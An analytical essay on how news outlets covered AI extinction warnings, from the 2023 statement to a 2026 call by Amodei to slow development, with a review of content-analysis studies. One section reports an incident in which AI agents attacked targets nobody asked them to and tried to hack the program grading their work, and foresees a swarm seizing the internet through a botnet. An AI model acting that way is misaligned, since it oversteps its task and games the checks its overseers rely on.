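CNN, CNBC, Time and Fox Business named the industry before the scientists, reversing the Center's order. Fox News instead credited the warning to experts, in *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'* (Cohen, 2023). That item is from the programme *America's Newsroom* and is dated a day after the statement.

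Newsrooms had good journalistic reasons to lead with the executives. Scientists had been warning about AI all spring, but it was newer and stranger for the people selling the technology to sign a sentence about extinction. Altman was also much better known to the general public than Bengio. But while readers may ask whether a scientist's warning is right, with a chief executive's warning they may also ask why someone would build a thing they believe could end humanity, and whether the warning is a way to advertise the product or shape regulation. Putting Altman's name first can therefore make the same 22 words more credible to some readers and less credible to others.

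### From a priority to a level of risk

Headlines also changed the claim. The signatories had asked for the risk from AI to be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Time's *AI Is as Risky as Pandemics and Nuclear War, Top CEOs Say* and CNBC's *A.I. poses human extinction risk on par with nuclear war* instead compared the risks themselves.

How much priority a risk deserves depends on more than its likelihood. Someone who put the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a thousand, and the chance of nuclear war at one in ten, could consistently sign the statement. They might think extinction so much worse than a war with survivors that even a small chance of it deserved attention, or that too few people were working to prevent it. The same person could reasonably refuse to sign a claim that AI was as risky as nuclear war. Some signatories probably did believe that stronger claim,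 but their signatures are not evidence that they did.

Time and CNBC took the change from the press release, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", so it would be unfair to treat their headlines as a sign that they exaggerate. But the organisation that issued the statement had an interest in making the comparison as striking as possible, and the newsrooms could have checked the statement's single sentence in a few seconds.

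Time's headline also added a remedy with the words "Urging Global Cooperation". Governments could treat AI safety as a global priority without cooperating, by each pursuing it at home or by competing over it. In Robert Entman's terms, the editors supplied the part of the frame that the statement had left almost blank. The addition was modest and plausible, but a reader of the headline alone would have thought the chief executives had called for international action, a more definite request than the one they signed.

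Fox Business' *Mitigating 'risk of extinction from AI' should be global priority* stayed closest to the statement's wording. The headline quoted the statement directly, kept the word "priority" and made no comparison with nuclear war. The first sentence was even milder, mentioning only a new warning about "the risks associated with artificial intelligence", and extinction appeared in the quotation that followed. Beside the report ran a video about investors' optimism over AI and the state of the consumer, in which the presenter Charles Payne also discussed the discount chain Dollar Tree cutting its profit forecast.

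CNN and Fox News put quotation marks around "extinction" in their headlines. Such marks usually show only that the newsroom is quoting someone, but around a single alarming word they can also look like doubt. CNBC and Time used no quotation marks and attributed the claim with a verb, "warn" in one case and "say" in the other.

### CNN's report in detail

CNN's *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of 'extinction' risk* (Fung, 2023) began with "AI industry leaders, academics and even some celebrities" calling for a reduction in "the risk of global annihilation". It listed Altman and Hinton first, followed by executives and researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and, last, the one celebrity it named, the musician Grimes. Bengio, the second scientist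 named in the press release, does not appear.

The word "even" makes the breadth of the list part of the news, and perhaps slightly comic. Fung also strengthened the request a little, since the statement asked for the threat to be a global priority and his first sentence made it a "top" one. He was more cautious than Time about the number of signatories, counting "dozens" where Time mentioned hundreds of scientists and experts besides the chief executives. Both descriptions could fit the same list if one counts everybody and the other only the prominent names, but they give different impressions of how widely the concern was shared.

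After the list, Fung wrote that AI experts had said artificial general intelligence was still a long way off, and that current chatbots "do not think for themselves" but largely reproduce patterns in their training data. He named none of these experts and did not say whether they disagreed with the statement. His paragraph is a weaker rebuttal than it looks, because the statement concerned what AI might become. Many people who worried about extinction in 2023 would have accepted that existing chatbots were not the danger, and Stuart Russell had told CNN's viewers much the same in April.

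Three paragraphs later, Hinton, one of the technology's pioneers, recalls that he had "suddenly" realised "that these things are getting smarter than us". Readers have just read that the technology is far from human-level intelligence and doesn't think. Serious researchers held each view, but Fung did not explain how the two fit together, or that they might answer different questions, one about how the systems work and the other about how fast they are improving.

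The only objection that gets a direct reply is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Fung reported that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had written on Twitter that the statement did not prevent anyone from dealing with algorithmic bias or misinformation. Hendrycks argued that societies could manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. But here too, no one in the article makes the objection, so readers saw only the reply. The reply also settles less than it appears to, because officials and newspapers have limited time, and being able to address two problems does not guarantee that they will spend time on both.

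Fung traced the statement to developments in business. ChatGPT's success had intensified an "arms race" among technology companies, and hype and investment had prompted calls for regulation before anything serious went wrong. The lawmakers and campaigners he mentioned had raised alarms about misinformation and lost jobs. Hinton's remark contained a version of one of the three premises behind the extinction argument, capability. The article did not explain the other two, why a capable system would have aims that conflict with ours and why people could not stop it. Hendrycks's comparison with atomic scientists warning about their own creation came closest to an explanation, but while readers know how a nuclear bomb kills people, the article did not describe how AI could.

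The other reports also leaned towards business. CNBC and Time put executives in the headline, and Fox Business presented industry leaders to an audience interested in companies and markets. None of the headlines made it a story of conflict between firms or gave a politician a leading part. Time called the statement the chief executives' "most unified" yet, which made agreement among competitors part of the news. Several newsrooms thus chose to lead with the same people on the same day, against the order suggested by the press release. Coverage of one statement cannot establish that they do so habitually, and May 2023 was an unusual month because Altman and his competitors were already prominent in the news.

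Readers sometimes found these reports on other outlets' websites. CNN's article also appeared on the site of KION 46, a local television station, and a site for the hedge-fund industry reposted the opening of CNBC's. Someone who distrusts CNN might accept the same article from a local station they have watched for years, or might not notice the small line crediting CNN. Researchers studying whether trust in an outlet affects belief therefore have to decide whether to measure trust in the outlet that wrote the article or in the one that republished it.

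### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In a statement of October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, made a more demanding request. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

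Both conditions matter to an accurate report. The word "ban" in a headline leaves it unclear whether the signatories object to superintelligence in principle. "Pause" suggests that development would later resume, but the statement included no such promise. The public-support condition also has no equivalent in the 2023 sentence. Even if engineers proved a system safe, the prohibition would still stand if the public did not want it.

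Its signatories gave editors an unusually wide choice. They included Hinton and Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, formerly chief strategist to President Trump, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser, and Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Two invented headlines illustrate how much could depend on that choice:

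> Pioneers of AI call for a halt to superintelligence.
>
> Bannon and the Sussexes unite against superintelligent AI.

Both would be true. The first presents a judgement by people who know the subject, while the second presents an odd alliance, where it is bigger news that these people agree at all than what they agree on. Bannon's or Beck's name might make the warning look less like a left-wing cause to a conservative reader, though Bannon's would make some conservatives suspicious.

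It is an open question whether CNN, CNBC, The Economist, Time or Fox News gave the conservative signatories prominence. Answering it would require checking where Bannon's name appears, since a name in a headline is more prominent than one in the twelfth paragraph, and comparing how the outlet treated the liberal signatories. An outlet that listed Bannon, Rice and Prince Harry together would be stressing the breadth of the coalition, while one that led with Bannon and left out Rice would be presenting a conservative cause.

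### Amodei's call for a slowdown

The wording of Amodei's essay was also fixed, but the essay was too long for any news report to reproduce in full. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) began with the benefits of AI. Amodei expected AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentioned his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later and his own early cancer. He then named three risks: losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption.

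Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down now. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy had predicted this loop in Time in February 2023. Amodei said it was starting to happen across the industry, including at his own company, and feared that AI could improve too fast for people to understand and control it.

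The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. Individual agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack into the program that was grading its work. The hacking attempt resembles the specification gaming of the boat that drove in circles to collect points. The unrequested attacks are more worrying. They bear on the claim that AI systems with misaligned goals would seek power, for which Rose Hadshar had found no public example in 2023.

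No one was hurt, and Amodei granted that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm behaving the same way might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse possible after that. The forecast holds only if models become more capable while their alignment stays about as poor as it was. His proposal was meant to give companies time to fix the misalignment.

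That proposal had three steps. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of the other companies. The proposal did not call for a halt to training models. He thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, when the available systems were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and compared learning about the dangers from them to studying human psychology by experimenting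 on bacteria.

Amodei's argument differs from the 2023 sentence. He gave reasons, described a catastrophe short of extinction, and made specific recommendations. He discussed loss of control alongside commercial competition, law and relations with authoritarian states, so reports on risk, business or politics could all quote him accurately.

Newsrooms outside the five wrote several of those versions. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* treated the essay as a warning about danger. In its summary, CBS News wrote that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet "in as little as six months". Amodei gave a range of six to twelve months, and he offered it as a worry about what a more capable swarm could do. CBS News kept the "could" but gave only the more alarming end of the range. That omission lost less of his meaning than the omission of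 "most likely" from Peter Doocy's question at the White House.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) treated the warning as a market event. It presented the risk as a fall in the share prices of AI chip makers, and its headline reassured investors that the wider AI trade would survive. The story appeared on Sunday 13 September, the day after Amodei's call and before American stock markets reopened, so it was a forecast of how investors would react. A financial news service can reasonably ask what a slowdown would do to chip sales. Investors can be right that a warning will not move the market whether or not the warning is true, but a reader could easily mistake their calm for a judgement about the danger.

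The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported the essay alongside an event from a few days earlier, when the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The pairing adds a conflict and perhaps a motive, since it could suggest that Amodei was responding to a public embarrassment. He attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the swarm. The order of events doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

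None of these reports shows how CNN, CNBC, The Economist, Time or Fox News covered the essay, and Bloomberg's market story is not evidence that CNBC ran one. Even a single outlet can be hard to classify. ABC News published two wire stories about the proposed slowdown, both last updated on 16 September, about 17 hours apart. The headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described a consensus that would be hard to put into practice, and the summary said Amodei and Altman agreed that development needed to slow down. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement over a coordinated slowdown.

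The two headlines are compatible, because companies can agree that AI is moving too fast and still fight over who should slow down and who should enforce it. The industry's position may also have shifted during the day. But a researcher who collected only one of the stories would have recorded ABC News as reporting agreement if it was the first and conflict if it was the second. The comparison of the 2023 reports has the same weakness, because it uses only one article or broadcast item from each outlet.

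## How much coverage existential risk gets, and how it varies with an outlet's politics

Researchers use content analysis, counting across thousands of articles, to measure how much AI news concerns extinction and whether conservative outlets give it more room than liberal ones. In the largest such count, which runs to October 2024, existential risk appears in about one in fourteen of the articles that mention any harm from AI.

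### How a pile of articles becomes a percentage

In a content analysis, researchers first choose a corpus, the set of articles to study. They then write a coding scheme that defines the categories and what belongs in each. They test whether their coders, human or machine, apply the scheme consistently before counting how often each category appears. Each of these steps can distort the result.

For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language news organisations for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and retrieved 48,201 articles. Some were false hits, such as "Air India", and many others mentioned AI only in passing, so they kept only the 8,924 articles in which AI was a central topic. Without this filter, the same coverage would have produced a far smaller share of articles about any particular AI risk.

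Coverage is hard to count when the categories in a coding scheme overlap. If an article describes terrorists using AI to design a virus that could kill everyone, researchers could reasonably code that as misuse, weapons or existential risk. If the scheme allows only one label for each harm, it won't be counted in the other two categories.

Researchers check human coders by having two or more people label the same sample separately and measuring how much they agree. They often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When a language model does the coding, they compare its labels with human labels. Recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds, and precision is the share of the cases it flags that are true.

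The choice of model can still affect the results. Piper and Pearman asked two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the moral of each article in a few keywords, and counted an article as cautionary if the keywords included terms such as "risk", "safety" or "privacy". For the same articles and prompts, the odds of a cautionary keyword were about half as high with GPT-4o as with Gemini. Some rearrangements of the prompt also changed how negative the articles appeared.

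### The count across 27 countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. Their 41 search terms included "virtual reality" and "driverless car", which bring in many stories unlikely to mention extinction. They kept only articles from national news sites with a rating for political bias, which left 163,314. Because of paywalls, registration pages and dead links, they could download the text of only 42,853. These articles came from 168 sites in 27 countries, with 43 percent from the United States.

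GPT-4o picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarised each harm in a sentence, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, with an intercoder agreement (alpha) of 0.97, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. An article that mentioned several harms could count in several categories.

| Category | Typical content | Share of the 16,312 articles |
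|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abusive or sexual material, help with weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, misalignment | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk thus ranks fifth of six, but the researchers started with twelve categories. They dropped the other six, which include large subjects such as malfunctions and governance, because GPT-4o too often failed to recognise them. Counting individual harms across all twelve categories puts existential risk ninth. That ranking is less reliable because it depends on the labels GPT-4o applied badly, but it is a reason not to read "fifth of six" as fifth among all the risks in the news.

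The percentage also shrinks with a different denominator. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, which is 7.2 percent of those reporting a harm but 2.8 percent of all the articles whose text the researchers had. Existential risk made up 3.5 percent of the individual harms. All three figures are correct, so a critic could pick one to argue that the press was obsessed with extinction or another to argue that it ignored the subject.

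GPT-4o probably overcounted existential harms. In the hand-coded sample, the researchers found 38. GPT-4o applied the label to about 48 summaries, including about 36 of those 38, so roughly a quarter of its labels were wrong. If its error rates were the same across the whole corpus, the true share of articles would be nearer 6 percent than 7, though 38 cases are too few for a precise correction.

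The instructions to GPT-4o, as printed in the paper's appendix, also appear to contain a mistake. They define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, with a focus on fairness and transparency, which is almost word for word the definition of a separate ethical category. The hand-coded categories list a more sensible definition, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. GPT-4o could hardly have found 36 of the 38 cases by following the printed text, so either the category's name was enough to guide it or the mistake is only in the appendix.

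The existential risk category includes a loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict, which people might survive. But harms involving chemical or biological weapons were classed as content safety, so the existential figure would leave out some stories about a human using AI to cause a catastrophe. The figure therefore measures coverage of the loss-of-control argument more closely than coverage of all the ways AI might end humanity.

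### Outlets on the left and right

Allaham and colleagues took each outlet's political leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose reviewers place news sites on a scale from left to right. Existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of the risk articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning ones. Environmental harm was more common in left-leaning outlets, appearing in 2.4 percent of their risk articles compared with 0.7 percent on the right.

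Right-leaning outlets in the sample mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles about AI's harms compared with 6.8%. Some of this gap may come from how many harms each article lists. In North America, right-leaning outlets also mentioned societal and legal risks more often, and an article that lists several harms is more likely to include extinction than one about a single lawsuit.

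The regional figures need more caution because some are based on very few articles. Existential risk was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 percent, compared with 6.7 percent in North America. Among right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand it reached 23.1 percent, the highest figure for any group, but the reported percentages would fit three articles out of 13. In Asia, where right-leaning outlets also had the highest share, the study included only 25 articles from them.

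The same team looked more closely at politics, but only for the United States, in a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They used the same database (GDELT), the same period (January 2022 to October 2024) and nearly identical search terms. The sample was 31,252 articles from 115 sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o found harms in 12,385 of them, nearly 8,000 from American sites. The two studies probably share many articles, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

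The second study used the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from 56 earlier lists of risks. GPT-4o matched human coders much better on these. Right-leaning American outlets most often reported malicious use, in 43.1 percent of their risk articles. Left-leaning outlets most often reported socioeconomic and environmental harm, in 36.7 percent, but reported malicious use almost as often, in 36.2 percent. The two groups differed more on socioeconomic and environmental harm, which appeared in only 25.7 percent of right-leaning outlets' risk articles.

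The two sides also meant different things by misuse and discrimination, which the percentages don't show. On misuse, right-leaning outlets wrote about governments making AI "woke" or using it to suppress conservative views, while left-leaning outlets wrote about AI spreading extremist content and conspiracy theories about voter fraud. On discrimination, right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had shown America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets reported that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of colour.

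This scheme puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with unreliable chatbots, opaque decisions and the welfare of AI systems. About 20 percent of American risk articles fell into that category, so the figure includes more than coverage of existential risk. Allaham and colleagues noticed that, within the category, right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about systems that were unreliable or easy to break. This fits the 9.1 and 6.8 percent in the larger study, but it comes from reading examples, and they gave no separate count.

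It is also unclear how much of this is politics. The table shows the American sites by their rated leaning.

| Leaning | Share of US risk articles | Largest contributors | Articles on socioeconomic or environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 12% | Mashable, Slate, Vox | 36.7% |
| Left-centre | 53% | Business Insider, The Washington Post, CNBC | 37.7% |
| Least biased | 6% | Benzinga, Channel NewsAsia, UPI | 35.1% |
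| Right-centre | 23% | Forbes, Fortune, Fox Business | 40.2% |
| Right | 6% | Hot Air, NewsBusters, The Daily Caller | 25.7% |

Political leaning and type of publication vary together in this sample, so the percentages cannot separate their effects. If conservatism alone made outlets ignore jobs and inequality, the right-centre group's figure would fall between those of the centre and the right. Instead it is the highest, presumably because Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business cover business, which includes jobs. The right-leaning group consists largely of political commentary sites. About a quarter of its articles came from NewsBusters, which exists to criticise liberal bias in the media, and this helps explain why the group often complained that AI systems favour liberal news sources.

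The study's lists of contributors include CNBC (458 articles), Fox News's sister channel Fox Business (248), CNN (161) and The Economist (26), but not Time or Fox News. The smallest contributor among the five right-leaning sites listed supplied 26 articles, so Fox News supplied no more than that, if it was in that group. The figures for the right are therefore a poor guide to Fox News. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, studied how Fox News has discussed AI risks since the release of ChatGPT. The paper's title refers to "red-techno scares", which resemble the stories about woke AI on right-leaning sites more than they resemble Peter Doocy's question about everyone on Earth dying.

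### Newspapers behind the paywall

A corpus made of pages that anyone can download tends to miss articles from subscription newspapers. The American study included 503 articles from The Washington Post and 366 from The New York Times, but it lost more than 80 percent of the articles it had identified, probably most heavily from papers that charge their readers. Other researchers have used library databases to get articles from those papers.

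*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, generally with an alpha above 0.80. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so they show how elite newspapers covered AI before extinction risk became general news.

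Only "a few articles" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. About 9 percent mentioned unforeseen risks or described AI as a runaway train, a broader category that includes some fears about control. By far the most common complaint, in 53 percent of articles, was that AI did not work well enough, and journalists who think this have little reason to ask whether it will escape human control. Nine in ten articles focused on the present, and terms such as "superintelligence" were almost absent.

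The three papers differed considerably in tone. At The Wall Street Journal, 58 percent of articles focused mainly on benefits and 27 percent mainly on costs. At The Washington Post, 50 percent focused mainly on costs and 29 percent mainly on benefits, with The New York Times in between. The Journal is both the most conservative of the three and the most concerned with business, so, as with Forbes and Fox Business, either trait could explain its tone. It also published articles attacking exaggerated claims about AI, so its positive tone did not mean its reporters believed everything companies told them.

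João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the months after ChatGPT's release. Their study, *Less hype, more drama*, found that all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. It describes the coverage as a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over a technology and journalists take part in the story as well as report it.

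Magalhães and Smit argue that the papers presented AI's arrival as inevitable but its outcome as open. This helps explain how an article can be alarming and still suit the industry, since readers who believe AI will come whatever anyone does may worry about it but have no reason to consider refusing it. Magalhães thought journalists should have given more space to people who called for radical resistance. The finding is an interpretation of the coverage, and the university's account gives no figures for how often extinction came up, so it can't be used to check the percentages from the larger corpora.

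### Panic and promotion

*How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* sets out two opposed conclusions that critics of the press have drawn about AI coverage. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, describes an "AI panic" in which journalists put claims about extinction first, drawing attention away from discrimination and environmental damage. Rasmus Nielsen, who wrote the article while directing the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, thinks the larger problem is coverage that follows the industry and accepts its claims.

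Older British evidence supports Nielsen. In 2018, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the same institute found that nearly 60 percent of British news articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the articles' sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A later review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues found that coverage was mostly positive about AI and framed it in economic terms. But nearly all of this research was done before the chatbot boom, and so before the risk of extinction became news.

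Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied British headlines about ChatGPT and AI in early 2023. They found that some promised AI would solve society's problems and others warned of imminent danger. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites their work as evidence that warnings predominated. It also quotes Nicholas Diakopoulos, a co-author of both of the large counts, on "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". Headlines are likely to be the most alarming part of the coverage, since an editor has only a few words to attract a reader, and a study of headlines can't show what the articles said.

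The two British studies also differed in their findings on politics. Brennen and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. A few years later, Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation. Coverage may have changed, or the reason may be that Roe and Perkins studied headlines, which have less room for an outlet's politics than articles do.

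Extinction did not dominate AI news in the period to October 2024, contrary to the complaint about panic. Existential risk's share was 7.2 percent even with the denominator most favourable to that complaint. Allaham and colleagues concluded that the press was more concerned with tangible present harms than with the dangers of superintelligence. The complaint could still hold for prominent stories or particular weeks, because their count gives the same weight to a front-page story and a paragraph on a local news site, and it averages over 34 months. Spread evenly, the 1,180 or so articles on existential risk would come to about 35 a month across 27 countries, but they more likely came in bursts after events such as the pause letter and the extinction statement. Someone who followed the news only in those weeks could honestly remember extinction as a dominant theme.

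A percentage also can't show whether coverage is excessive. Whether 7 percent seems too low or too high depends on whether a person thinks the extinction argument is sound. Critics who call the coverage a panic are claiming that it goes beyond what the evidence warrants, so they have to defend a view about the risk itself, which they can't do by counting articles.

Calling the whole press optimistic about AI is also too simple. In the 208 elite newspaper articles, benefits outweighed costs overall, 46 percent to 37, but two of the three papers leaned the other way, and disappointment with AI was more common than grand promises. The North American newspapers in Piper and Pearman's study (the same three plus Canada's The Globe and Mail) treated AI negatively in about 33 percent of articles between January 2022 and September 2024, compared with 13 to 15 percent for China, India and the Middle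 East. The North American newspapers also drew cautionary morals more often, by 15 percentage points, but two-thirds of that difference disappeared once Piper and Pearman accounted for the articles' generally more negative tone.

They argue that North American papers are more negative in general, not just about AI. As evidence, they report that 41 percent of the North American articles their filter rejected as not really about AI were rated negative. That would mean these papers cover AI less negatively than other subjects. But the prompts in their appendix show that they asked the models how each story represented AI, which is an odd question about an article on another subject, so this comparison deserves less confidence than the regional difference.

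Panic and promotion can also occur in a single article. In the Fortune commentary *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that warnings of extinction can advertise how powerful the technology is. Vicsek and colleagues use the term "doomsday hype" for this combination of very high expectations about AI's abilities and an emphasis on catastrophe. A report of a chief executive's warning could therefore support both groups of critics. The advertising effect has no bearing on whether the warning is true, and coding articles as positive or negative would miss it.

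### Since October 2024

The two large corpora end in October 2024, and there appears to be no comparable count of existential-risk coverage for 2025 or 2026. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, measured AI coverage overall. Across more than 1,600 English-language news outlets from January 2025 to June 2026, about 10 percent of all stories mentioned AI, compared with about 2 percent for climate change. With this much AI news, existential risk could keep the same small share of it and still reach many more readers than in 2023.

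The share of coverage given to existential risk probably rose, at least briefly, in September 2026. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) reported "massive media coverage" that month of Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill humanity, and said that the White House and critics of the technology industry questioned the motives behind it. Complaints about the press followed immediately. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused journalists of spending weeks falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objected that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption left out data centres and AI weapons. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*,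 Linehan (2026) thought the coverage didn't give people enough answers.

These writers were describing a wave of coverage that the older counts don't include, so Allaham and colleagues' figure of 7.2 percent doesn't rebut a complaint about September 2026. Bode's impression also covers only a few weeks and isn't evidence about earlier years. A new count would have to separate articles that endorsed Coxon's warning from those that reported it sceptically, because a simple tally of articles mentioning extinction would include both.

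Nearly all of this research leaves out television, which is a serious gap here because four of the seven items in the Existential Risk Observatory's survey were videos. Counts of articles on CNN's website are a poor guide to how often its presenters discuss extinction, or for how long. Studying broadcasts is now technically feasible. The GDELT Project (2026) gave a language model transcripts of a day's broadcasts from CNN, MS NOW and Fox News in March 2026 and had it compare their themes. With several years of such transcripts, researchers could measure airtime as well as count mentions, and so distinguish a ten-minute interview from a passing joke.

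## Which experts spoke, and what they disagreed about

A person has standing in the news when journalists quote or interview them as someone whose view counts. Scholars use the term to distinguish people who argue their own case from people whom others only discuss. Eliezer Yudkowsky had standing in Time, which published his article. He had almost none at the White House briefing the next day, because Peter Doocy attributed his prediction to an unnamed expert and nobody in the room could ask Yudkowsky to explain it.

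An expert can give viewers evidence, meaning reasons and observations that would be just as good coming from anyone else. Stuart Russell did this on CNN with his example of a machine that takes a request for coffee too literally, which viewers can think through without knowing who he is. An expert also lends authority, which gives viewers reason to believe a claim because the speaker is in a position to know. That authority covers only the expert's area of expertise, so viewers have more reason to trust a computer scientist on how engineers train a language model than on how an army would respond to an attack. Viewers may also take an expert's view as a sign of what other experts think, but one guest is a poor sign of that because producers don't pick guests at random.

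In September 2026, Jacob Coxon told Anderson Cooper on CNN that the human species might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus, who had called for a pause on CNBC in 2023, objected in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He thought Coxon's roughly three years at OpenAI and Anthropic qualified him to report what people there believe, but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. Marcus complained that the media too rarely make this distinction.

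Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had publicly backed Coxon. He wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, and that he put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. His post is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but weaker evidence that they are right. He also wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. An employee is well placed to know that, and it bears directly on the danger.

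### Who gets quoted

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers 1,588 articles about AI from eight newspapers, a quality paper and a tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Eleven trained coders recorded every interpretation of AI in the articles and who offered it. Journalists supplied 62.6 percent of the interpretations, business figures 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent. Of the interpretations that didn't come from journalists, about 36 percent came from business figures and about 31 percent from scientists. An expert's quotation therefore usually appears in a story that a reporter has already interpreted.

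Software produced very different figures for the same coverage, 32.8 percent for politicians and 14.6 percent for journalists. It counted people and organisations that were the subject of a sentence, so a president who signed an order was counted even if the article didn't report his opinion. The coders' figures are therefore a better measure of standing.

Zai and colleagues put predictions of extinction and predictions of a golden age in the same category. Within it, they found that scientists were mostly optimistic, while campaign groups, citizens and experts from outside science more often made apocalyptic predictions. But the articles they studied end on 17 November 2022, less than two weeks before ChatGPT's release, and none come from CNN, CNBC, The Economist, Time or Fox News. The findings show who usually spoke about AI before the risk of extinction became general news.

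*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, covers the six months that followed, in British newspapers only. Andrea Horváthová collected 196 relevant articles from 33 newspapers and analysed five in detail. Most of the 196 mentioned existential risk only in passing. The five typically presented the danger by quoting someone influential, gave little evidence for it, and then moved on to another subject, such as jobs or Scottish industry. They repeatedly mentioned Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, and most treated academics and company heads as a single group of experts.

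Five articles can't show how common this was, and Horváthová chose them to cover a range of approaches. She said openly that she opposes talk of distant AI catastrophes. She also wrongly named Nick Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which matters because her study examines who is connected to whom.

Two of the five articles in her sample argue against panic, which also complicates her conclusion that a few industry voices dominate. In The Guardian, the novelist Stephen Marche dismissed the extinction scenario as a distraction, and in The Times, two Oxford professors argued that humans were still in control. The British press did publish sceptics, then, but in separate articles. Someone who read only The Independent's report on the extinction statement, another of the five, would have come across Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis but neither of those arguments.

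### Russell and Marcus

Russell and Marcus both signed the pause letter. On 7 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter's date, they appeared together on the writer Sam Harris's podcast. The notes to the episode, *The Trouble with AI* (Harris, 2023), list the limitations of deep learning and a possible "misinformation apocalypse" alongside the control problem and emergent goals (goals that nobody deliberately gave a system). The notes do not attribute topics to either guest, but that spring Marcus usually spoke about misinformation and unreliable systems, and Russell about control.

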